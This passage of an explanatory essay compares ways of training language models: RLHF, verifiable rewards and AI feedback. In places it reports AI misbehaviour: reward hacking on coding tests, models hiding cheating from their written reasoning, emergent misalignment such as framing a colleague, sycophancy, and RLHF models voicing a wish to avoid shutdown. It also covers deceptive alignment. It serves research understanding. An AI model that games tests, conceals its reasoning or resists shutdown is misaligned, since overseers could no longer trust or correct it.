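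People can also give feedback in words, which can be used to train a model without reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers used 100 written comments from people to improve a model's summaries, then fine-tuned on the improved versions. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 35% for InstructGPT's summaries.

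For tasks like these, good examples can teach a model most of the desired behavior, and the evidence that RLHF adds a lot more is weaker than its reputation suggests. RLHF's advantage should grow on tasks where good examples are hard to write. Stiennon and colleagues made this argument, and people already preferred their models' summaries to the ones the models were first trained to imitate. Developers still usually follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, rather than stopping at fine-tuning as LIMA did.

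### Whether a predictor is safer

Some safety researchers thought that models trained only to predict were fairly safe, and that human feedback might make them less so. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked what people could do with such a model. They pictured it as a model of the world together with a "camera", the process that collects text from the world for the training data. A prompt gives the model some of what the camera saw, and the model infers what else it would see. For instance, someone could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for what the researcher wrote a year later.

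They thought this safer mainly because it seemed less likely to produce deceptive alignment, where a model has some other goal and behaves well in training because that serves the goal. They expected deceptive alignment to be more likely when the intended goal is complicated compared with the simplest long-term goal the model could have. "Predict the next token" is simple once the model understands the world, while "satisfy human preferences" is still complicated at that point because training has to pin down what counts as a preference. Pretraining also gives a model no direct reward for sacrificing accuracy now to gain something later, and little reason to work out its own situation.

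Some alignment researchers did not think next-token prediction was safe by default. A model asked for an extraordinarily good research paper might infer that an advanced AI wrote it, and predict what that AI would write, even if the AI was malicious. To predict people well, a model also has to represent how they plan for the long term, and later training could lead the model to use that ability to make its own plans.

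Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether RLHF leaves the model a predictor and only changes which text it predicts, or produces an agent that pursues reward. They called the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and thought it plausible. The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty gives it some support. Suppose every acceptable answer has a reward of 0 and every other answer minus infinity. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is then 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for the rest, so the best policy is the reference model restricted to acceptable answers. If GPT-3 answered the Moon prompt properly 10% of the time, the new policy would always answer it properly, and would choose among GPT-3's proper answers in the same proportions as before.

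But the formula only describes the outputs that training aims for, which a predictor and a deceptive agent could both produce. The formula also depends on the drift penalty, which several developers have since dropped, so there is less reason to expect the hypothesis to hold for newer models.

Perez's study found that some behaviours got worse with more RLHF. Models trained with more of it expressed stronger political views on gun rights and immigration, and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. This suggests that human ratings don't only remove bad behaviour, but it is weak evidence of danger, because a model's stated wishes may not predict its actions.

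Christiano thought RLHF was probably no less safe than imitation or prediction among equally useful models. He called the question complicated, suspected the differences were small, and thought people would have to settle it by experiment. The condition about usefulness matters a lot because, given the InstructGPT results, a fair comparison might be between a small model trained on human feedback and a far larger predictor, with whatever risks come with the extra capability. Christiano also said that almost all the changes critics blamed on RLHF appeared earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. He could not see what safety property a model lost when it went from predicting internet text to predicting human demonstrators.

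Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, put that last claim to the test for sycophancy. They used three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One test measured how often a model took the user's side on matters of opinion. Another challenged a model's correct answers and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The third looked for flattery and excessive tact in personal advice. The averages across the three models were:

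| Sycophancy score | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Abandoning correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Flattery in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in both directions. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The result therefore supports Christiano on this behaviour and counts against the hope that imitation would avoid the problem. The pretrained models flattered people less, but they were the quickest to give up a correct answer under pressure.

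The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used direct preference optimization or a similar method instead of a reward model and reinforcement learning. The result may not carry over to RLHF at a large AI company. *EvalSafetyGap* also notes that preference training can increase sycophancy when the comparison data reward agreement, so a different dataset could give a different result. No test of flattery can settle the worry about deceptive alignment, because a model hiding a goal could score well on such a test.

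## What checkable rewards teach and what they leave out

Besides next-token prediction, Cotra's list of automated rewards included others, such as winning games and proving theorems. These measure success directly, and flattery has no effect on a program that checks arithmetic. Since 2025, developers have relied heavily on such rewards to teach language models to reason, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is the strongest automated alternative to human feedback so far.

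### How a program marks an answer

The developer needs questions with known answers. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box at the end. A program finds that answer and compares it with the reference. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, write the reward like this:

$$r_{\text{ver}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y) \equiv a(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

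Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the model's whole response, $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in it, and $a(x)$ is the reference answer. The sign $\equiv$ means "is equivalent to", so a good checker accepts both 1/2 and 0.5. For a programming task, the checker runs the model's code on a set of tests. This reward replaces the reward model's score $r(x,y)$, and the rest of the training can stay the same.

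A single 1 or 0 for a long piece of reasoning doesn't tell the model which step was good. The model learns by comparing several attempts at the same question. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had their model answer each question 16 times and gave each answer an advantage, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

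Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, it gets nearly +4. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

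A model must already solve a question occasionally before RLVR can make it reliable. Guo and colleagues point out that their pretraining data contained a lot of maths and code, which let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. RLVR therefore depends on next-token prediction, just as human feedback does.

### The case for checkable rewards

The first advantage of checkable rewards is that they provide correct labels in huge numbers. Guo and colleagues trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, so their program marked about 5.3 million answers. A reward model can also score millions of answers, but its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers become less like the ones people rated.

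DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no human-written solutions to imitate. Its reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following the required format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised this to 86.7%. The responses became much longer, and the model began to check its work, go back over steps and try other approaches. Guo and colleagues suspected that human-written solutions can hold a model back, because people tend to leave out the checking and false starts.

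*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) turned that suspicion into a general argument. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, David Silver is DeepMind's head of reinforcement learning, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, was his doctoral supervisor. The article connects the essay with Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that the biggest advances in AI have come from general methods with a lot of computing power, and that human insight built into the system has mattered less.

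Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement. An expert who rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it judges the advice without seeing its effects. If the advice is better than the expert realises, it gets a low rating and the system learns to stop giving it. Silver and Sutton think this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the system's performance, because the system can't get past what its raters appreciate. They propose grounded rewards, signals that come from the environment after the system has acted, such as a patient's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material.

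The best example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, even one that would look strange to a mathematician, so human judgment doesn't limit how good a system can become in this field.

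The argument is weaker in fields where people can recognise a good result that they couldn't have produced, such as the one-legged robot's backflips. Training on human judgment limits a system to what people can recognise as good, which is often well above what they can do. The limit matters most when a system's work is too long or too specialised for the rater to evaluate. Debate and recursive reward modelling are attempts to raise the limit.

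Silver and Sutton also keep a role for human feedback. They count a person's report that a cake was tasty as a grounded reward, because that person has eaten the cake, whereas an expert who approves the recipe has not. They also saw that a system pursuing one fixed signal would be hard to steer, so they sketched a reward function that users could adjust. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward. If the user was unhappy with the results, that feedback would change how the network combined the signals. A small amount of human feedback could then set the goal for a system that learns from a large amount of automated reward.

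This arrangement works only if users notice when something has gone wrong. Silver and Sutton hoped that people's signs of concern would correct a bad reward before it did much damage, though they admitted that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. They also expected that people would have fewer chances to step in when systems act alone for long periods, and that systems would be harder to interpret as they moved away from human ways of thinking. That same month, another Google DeepMind group published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The group also saw no reason why AI should stop at human level, but because people find it harder to supervise a system the further it surpasses them, it proposed using AI to help people judge.

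### Whether helpfulness comes with it

Cotra claimed in 2022 that a model trained on automated rewards would be helpful only if it happened to generalise that way. Yin and colleagues tested a small version of this claim. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open pretrained model with 4 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same reinforcement learning algorithm and settings. Only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward changed.

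The prompts were competition maths problems, web questions mostly about science and engineering, or ordinary chatbot requests. For the first two, the researchers could use a verifier that compared the final answer with a reference. For the web questions, the verifier was a small language model trained to make that comparison. The alternative was a reward model that scored the whole response without a reference answer.

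The maths test was MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the programming test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short tasks. Helpfulness was tested with AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. A language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of wins after an adjustment that stops longer answers from having an advantage.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
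|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training only on maths answers raised the helpfulness score from 4.3 to 29.9, so some of the benefit carried over. Most of that gain came in the first third of training, when the score reached 27.2. The chat run was at 42.4 by the same point and later rose to 61.2. More checkable questions didn't help much either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with the same verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3.

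The skills that carried over may have been fairly basic. A pretrained model often fails to finish an answer, and on Arena-Hard, another test of chat requests, the base model ran on until it hit the length limit in 25.6% of its responses. After maths training with a verifier, this fell to 3.2%. Learning to give an answer and stop would improve a chatbot's score whatever the subject. In a repeat of the experiment with a Llama model that had already been trained as an assistant, the maths verifier helped much less, raising the score from 20.8 to 23.3. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 35.1.

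Surprisingly, the chat run improved at maths about as much as the maths run did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness from the preferences it was trained on. Alternatively, both kinds of training may have mostly brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. That would explain why 1,000 chat prompts were enough for most of the gain in maths, while the helpfulness score was still rising at 5,000.

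Verifiers may still be necessary. They had a small advantage on the hardest problems, where the maths run scored 14.3% on recent AIME papers and the chat run scored 11.7%. Yin and colleagues also limited responses during training to 3,072 tokens and did not use the long reasoning that modern models do before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was allowed up to 65,536 tokens by the end of its training and gained 62 points on the AIME. Nobody has shown that a reward model could produce a similar gain.

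The helpfulness scores have several limitations. Language models did all the grading, and they may share tastes with the reward model, which is also a language model. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, all the scores fell. The maths run got 8.9, the web run with a verifier got 11.4 and the chat run got 21.9, so the order stayed the same but the gap between maths and chat shrank from 31 points to 13. The same pattern appeared with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but that is still a small model. The reward model may also not represent purely human preferences. It belongs to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose developers describe how they prepared the preference data as "Human-AI synergy", which suggests that AI did part of the labelling. The experiment is good evidence that a learned judge of quality teaches something a verifier doesn't, but much weaker evidence that the judge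 has to learn from people alone.

Cotra's scenario also involved a model that becomes smart enough to generalise, and a 4-billion-parameter model is a poor test of that. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a better test, since it has 671 billion parameters and did far better at maths than most people who enter the AIME. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2, and its responses were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

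DeepSeek turned the same pretrained model into a usable assistant in four stages, and Guo and colleagues measured it after each one:

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| 1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| 3. Fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
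| 4. Reinforcement learning with verifiers and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The second stage raised the maths score by 15 points and the helpfulness score by fewer than 6. The fourth raised the helpfulness score by more than 25 points and hardly changed the maths score. DeepSeek made several changes at once in that stage, so the reward models may not account for all of the gain, but no other change seems likely to have raised helpfulness so much. To judge helpfulness for the reward model, DeepSeek had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers instead of using people, and kept 66,000 of the comparisons.

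So far, Cotra's prediction looks mostly right. Checkable rewards produced some helpfulness as a by-product, but it levelled off well below what training with a learned judge of quality could produce. Her comparison assumed that developers would have to choose between the two, but they have not had to. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the order of the two kinds of training mattered more. Training on maths with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model gave the best MATH500 score of any run, 83.2, and a helpfulness score of 48.8. In the reverse order, the maths stage lowered the helpfulness score from 61.2 to 52.2. Z.ai trained GLM-5 in the first order, with its general stage last.

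### Where the checker runs out

RLVR needs a question with a reference answer and a program that can recognise that answer in any form. Both requirements exclude a lot of useful work, even within mathematics. A number is easy to check, but an equation, a matrix or a piecewise function can be written correctly in many ways, and a checker that follows fixed rules may not recognise all of them.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model asked to decide whether two answers were equivalent. People judged 168 cases in which the two disagreed, and o3 was right in 94% of them. Because the sample included only disagreements, it doesn't show how often math-verify is wrong overall. It does show that a "verifiable" reward can be wrong, and that the errors are likely to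 be concentrated in the more advanced questions.

Developers can avoid the problem by training on questions with simple answers. Aggarwal and colleagues found that most of the popular training sets consist of questions answered by a number, a multiple-choice option or a short phrase, and that these formats can be misleading. For example, a model given options can work backwards from them. When the researchers removed the options from a set of university-level maths and engineering questions, scores fell by 10 to 20%, and o3's fell from 69.1 to 62.9. They proposed training on questions with more complicated answers and using a strong language model as the checker. The reward then still depends on a correct reference answer, but a model makes the judgment.

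Outside maths and code, there may be no reference answer. Guo and colleagues listed this as a limit of their method. For tasks such as writing, they saw no reliable reward, so they used human annotation to create examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. Checking can also be slow. In early 2025 they had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took so long to run, and DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3. Z.ai has since trained GLM-5 on software repairs with checkable results, which suggests that slow tests were an engineering problem.

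When the reference answers are correct, no training signal is better than RLVR for those questions. Researchers therefore also use it as a ceiling in debate experiments, to see how close a judge without the answers can come.

### Whether checkable rewards are harder to cheat

Guo and colleagues did not use reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them during long training runs. In the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, they used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because they found that more could lead to reward hacking. They had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with only rule-based rewards. This is good practical evidence that a checker with a reference answer is harder to exploit than a model of human preferences. It also means that developers can train against a checker for much longer, which gives the policy more chances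 to find any fault in it.

Coding tasks have more flaws for a model to exploit than maths problems do. Tests cover only part of what the code is supposed to do, so a model may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. It then gets the same reward of 1 as a model that solved it, even though no reward model or human rater was involved.

The usual assumption was that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks would become worse at coding but do no further harm. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic challenged this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model general knowledge of ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on documents about them. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models. As expected, the model learned to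 cheat. It also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to coding, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Outsiders could not tell how far this depended on Anthropic's own models and methods. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, two from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, on coding tasks designed to allow cheating. For comparison, they trained some models on the same tasks with the opportunities to cheat removed.

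In one version, the instructions described the ways to cheat and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most training settings. In the other version, the researchers trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, and the instructions did not mention cheating. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

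The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues ran six tests, adapted from Anthropic's, and averaged the rates of bad behaviour. Among the document-trained models that went on to cheat, the average ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. The highest average came mostly from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. The larger Olmo model was significantly worse than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for the smaller one, because its comparison model had also drifted a little towards misbehaviour. In a run that combined both versions by accident, the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved less than before.

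MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the documents alone did not make their model misbehave, but in the replication they made two of the four models misbehave before any reinforcement learning. Some of the effect may therefore come from reading about cheating, and very little from being rewarded for it. Together, the two studies suggest that open models easily learn to cheat checkable rewards when they know how, and that broader misbehaviour sometimes follows, though nobody yet knows why.

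The drift penalty from ordinary RLHF offered no simple protection against cheating. A stronger penalty made one of the Olmo models more likely to cheat without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues found that the model would often work on an honest solution in its reasoning and then cheat in its answer. Reading the reasoning would not have caught these cases.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to repair their misaligned model with standard RLHF safety training on chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model carries out a job using tools. Developers increasingly use RLVR to train models for agentic work, so feedback on conversations can't be relied on to correct what that training gets wrong. They would need judgments of the agentic work itself, which is longer and much harder for a person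 to rate.

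## When the feedback comes from another AI model

DeepSeek trained the reward model for DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness on another model's judgments, without human ratings or a program that checked answers against a key. This method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), shares features with both the human feedback and the automated rewards that Cotra compares. A model judge can mark down an unhelpful essay, which a proof checker can't, but nobody has to read the essay. Human judgment still influences the reward, in ways that depend on how the developers set up the judge.

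### A model compares two answers

The simplest version replaces the human rater with a model and changes nothing else. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave the company's PaLM 2 model a Reddit post, two summaries and written instructions. After the model wrote out its reasons, the researchers asked which summary it preferred and read off the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2". If these were 0.6 and 0.4, they trained the reward model towards a 60% preference for the first summary instead of recording a plain vote for it. They also repeated the question with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results.

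People did not label the comparisons, but they influenced the labels. The researchers wrote several versions of the instructions and kept the one whose answers best matched existing human comparisons, using 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons for each task. They chose the final policy by combining another model's judgments with their own reading of about a dozen examples.

### A model applies written principles

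*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's method for training an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. The researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, using human feedback. When they asked it for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They told it to criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it, and the new version advised against the idea. They repeated this over a large set of prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

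In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate model chose between them according to one of 16 principles, picked at random. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers trained a reward model on the 182,831 resulting comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then continued as in ordinary RLHF. People still judged every comparison about helpfulness, but they influenced the judgments about harm only through the principles and a few worked examples.

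Bai and colleagues pointed out that anyone can read a short list of principles, while nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels. Changing the goal also requires only editing a sentence instead of paying for new labels. But they chose the principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and thought a wider group of people should rewrite them.

People also had to check the results. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to hostile prompts, because the reward model favoured such replies. The researchers noticed this and rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

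### A model grades against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. Lambert's *Lecture 7* gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some criteria are strict, such as naming exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and others are softer, such as using engaging language. The judge marks each one, and the marks add up to the reward. Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth 5, 3 and 1 points and takes off 2 points for a common mistake. An answer that meets the first two criteria but makes the mistake scores 6 out of 9.

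Rubrics became popular in 2025 as a way to extend RLVR to tasks without a single right answer. An expert can write a rubric by hand, but Lambert also describes a cheaper method in which a person writes general instructions and a model uses them to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. The person may then never see the question or the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which uses AI feedback as the baseline for debate, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe that attempts to fix the faults of model-made labels often bring back human experts to design rubrics and select data.

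### A model gives the reward directly

Lee and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model. They asked PaLM 2 to rate each answer from 1 to 10 and used the average rating, weighted by probability, as the reward. If PaLM 2 gave 7 and 8 a 50% probability each, the reward was 7.5. Unlike a reward model, a general-purpose judge doesn't go out of date as the policy changes, because it never trained on an early policy's answers. With a small version of PaLM 2 as the judge for both methods, people preferred this policy's summaries to those of a policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after an adjustment for length.

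Aggarwal and colleagues reduced the human contribution further by training the judge with verifiable rewards. The judge then compared several of the policy's answers at once, and its verdicts became the reward. They report that this worked better than conventional reward models and rule-based checkers, on maths and physics as well as on instructions that no program can check. It also worked better than a larger judge model without this training.

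Developers could go further and have models write the principles, pick the final policy and test it, so that nobody read any of the answers. The judge would still know a lot about what people like, because it learned from human writing during pretraining. But if people disliked the policy's behaviour, that would have no way to affect the reward, whereas in Constitutional AI the researchers could read the answers and change the principles. A reward signal like this would be fully automated for the purposes of Cotra's argument, even though a model was still making judgments.

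### How AI feedback compares with human feedback

Lee and colleagues ran the first direct comparison. They trained small PaLM 2 policies on human or AI labels for the same kinds of text, and people judged the results on about 2,000 test cases, with three raters for each. For the first two tasks, the table shows how often raters preferred each policy to a model with only supervised fine-tuning. For the third, it shows the share of answers they considered harmless, which was 64% for the supervised model.

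| Task | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful conversation | 64% | 63% |
| Helpful conversation, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless answers | 76% | 88% |

When raters compared models trained on AI feedback with models trained on human feedback, they were evenly split on summaries and preferred the AI-feedback model 52% of the time on helpfulness, too small a difference to show that either was better. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. Lambert's more recent estimates are under $0.01 for a model and $1 to $10 or more for a person.

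The reward models trained on human labels predicted new human judgments more accurately, by 5 percentage points on summaries and 8 on helpfulness, but the policies trained with them were no better. Either the extra accuracy didn't matter on these tasks or the test was too coarse to detect a difference. For summaries, training on both kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone.

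Bai and colleagues also found that crowdworkers rated their assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. But the people who made those labels had often picked evasive refusals as the more harmless answer. For the final test, Anthropic told a new group of workers to prefer answers that explained the objection, so the assistant trained on human labels was tested against a newer standard than the one it had learned from. The result is good evidence that written principles are quick to change, but weaker evidence that a model judges harm better than people do.

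More recently, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that people, when given help, filtered a large collection of preference data better than language models did. They started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked set, then added more comparisons that either language models or people had filtered. They scored each new reward model by how often it picked the better answer on a set of standard tests. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, which may be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar examples that people had labelled improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

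In a second experiment, the researchers varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new data | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The above, plus model-written guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The above, plus search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The first group of annotators gave plain human feedback, which produced a smaller gain than the 0.6-point differences the researchers had found between their batches of data before any relabelling. About two-thirds of the full 3.2-point gain came from letting people look up facts, have code run, and consult other models before making the final decision themselves.

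The researchers acknowledge that the language models that did the filtering may have been weak judges. They also tested the reward models without training assistants on them, and Lee and colleagues' results show that a better reward model doesn't always produce a better assistant. Still, a relatively small set of human labels guided language models and earlier reward models in selecting most of the 26 million comparisons used to train the final reward models.

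Model judges do worse at predicting the tastes of particular people. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), researchers showed a language model some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and asked it to predict the rest. The model was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the researchers thought its accuracy was too low to replace human evaluation.

### The biases of model judges

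The order of the answers can affect a model's choice. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 they tested chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 18% of cases. The smallest did so in 56%. A 2023 study by Zheng and others, cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that strong model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time but were biased towards longer answers and towards their own. Agreement also depends on how the developer asks. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), the largest Llama 3.1 model agreed with human labels about harmlessness 82% of the time when it scored each answer separately and 60% when it compared two. Christiano and colleagues had found that people, by contrast, were more consistent when making comparisons.

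Swapping the order of the answers corrects for position bias, but length bias is harder to correct. People often like longer answers too, so human raters would not easily catch it. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, policies trained on human labels and on AI labels wrote summaries of almost the same length, about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the fine-tuned model.

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are "high-noise, low-bias" and AI labels are "low-noise, high-bias". More data reduces noise but not bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI judge's probability of preferring an answer and the human probability. Suppose people would choose the longer of two answers 45% of the time and the judge would choose it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, human labels would train the reward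 model to score the longer answer 0.20 lower than the shorter one (ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20), while the judge's labels would train it to score the longer answer 0.41 higher. A million more labels from the same judge would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. A small set of human labels for the same kind of answers could reveal the error, which is a good reason to keep collecting some.

### Cheaper human judgment, or none

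Supporters of AI feedback can argue that it is human judgment at a lower price. The AI judge learned from people's writing, follows their instructions, and agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. Lee and colleagues' best judge matched human choices between summaries 78% of the time, compared with an estimated 73–77% agreement between people. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. But if raters are tired or careless, a consistent judge with published principles may represent what people want better than they do.

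The objection to AI feedback is that human approval was the point of the method. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, describes RLHF as "deeply rooted in the idea of keeping a human influence" on models. A person can object to something that nobody thought to write in the AI judge's principles. An AI judge can also share the mistakes of the model being trained, especially if both come from the same company or the same pretrained model. If both have learned the same false claim, the judge will reward it and training will make it more common. Asking the judge again, or averaging many of its answers, won't help.

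In Lee and colleagues' experiment on helpful conversation with direct rewards, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. People still preferred the trained policy to the starting model 66% of the time, so feedback can be useful even when the judge and policy share an origin. But those people were judging short conversations they could evaluate themselves, and they would have noticed many of the mistakes the two models had in common. Shared mistakes are a greater worry when models also do the final testing, or when the work is too difficult for people to check. None of these comparisons set out to measure how often a judge and a policy make the same mistake, so the size of the problem is unknown. Bai and colleagues accepted that their approach depends on the judge staying aligned as it becomes more capable, and warned that the approach could make decisions harder to see.

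### What is left of the first reason

Cotra's first reason was that human feedback rewards helpfulness directly, while automated rewards leave it to chance. AI feedback also rewards helpfulness directly, so the argument still favours a judge over text prediction or answer keys, but it no longer shows that the judge has to be a person. For summaries and short conversations, the evidence suggests a model can do most of the labelling without a noticeable loss of quality.

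Her hope that RLHF would move AI labs towards asking people has fared worse. According to Lambert, AI feedback became the default, although the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also cites studies from 2025 in which the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. This uses people where they are most useful, but it relies on recognising which comparisons are difficult, and a person may never see the mistakes a model makes confidently.

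## How human feedback fails under stronger optimisation

A reward learned from people is a measurable proxy for what people want. It can go wrong because the reward model mispredicts how a person would judge an output, or because the person misjudges the output.

Suppose a rater compares two summaries of a contract, one of which leaves out a penalty clause. If the rater would have noticed the gap but the reward model still gives the incomplete summary a higher score, the reward model has made the mistake. If the rater skims the contract and prefers the incomplete summary because it reads better, the reward model can predict that choice perfectly and still reward the wrong summary. More labels help with the first mistake because they provide more evidence of what raters notice, but if raters keep skimming, more labels only reinforce the second.

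Small errors of either kind may do little harm until a policy trains hard against them. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score higher than they should. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

### When the reward model mispredicts the person

Researchers had often seen results get worse after too much training against a reward model, but measuring the effect with human raters would have been too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against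 a proxy model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used d, the square root of the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ in the drift penalty. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R followed these formulas, with the starting model's average score set at zero:

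$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly errors in the proxy then lower it. Both depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data.

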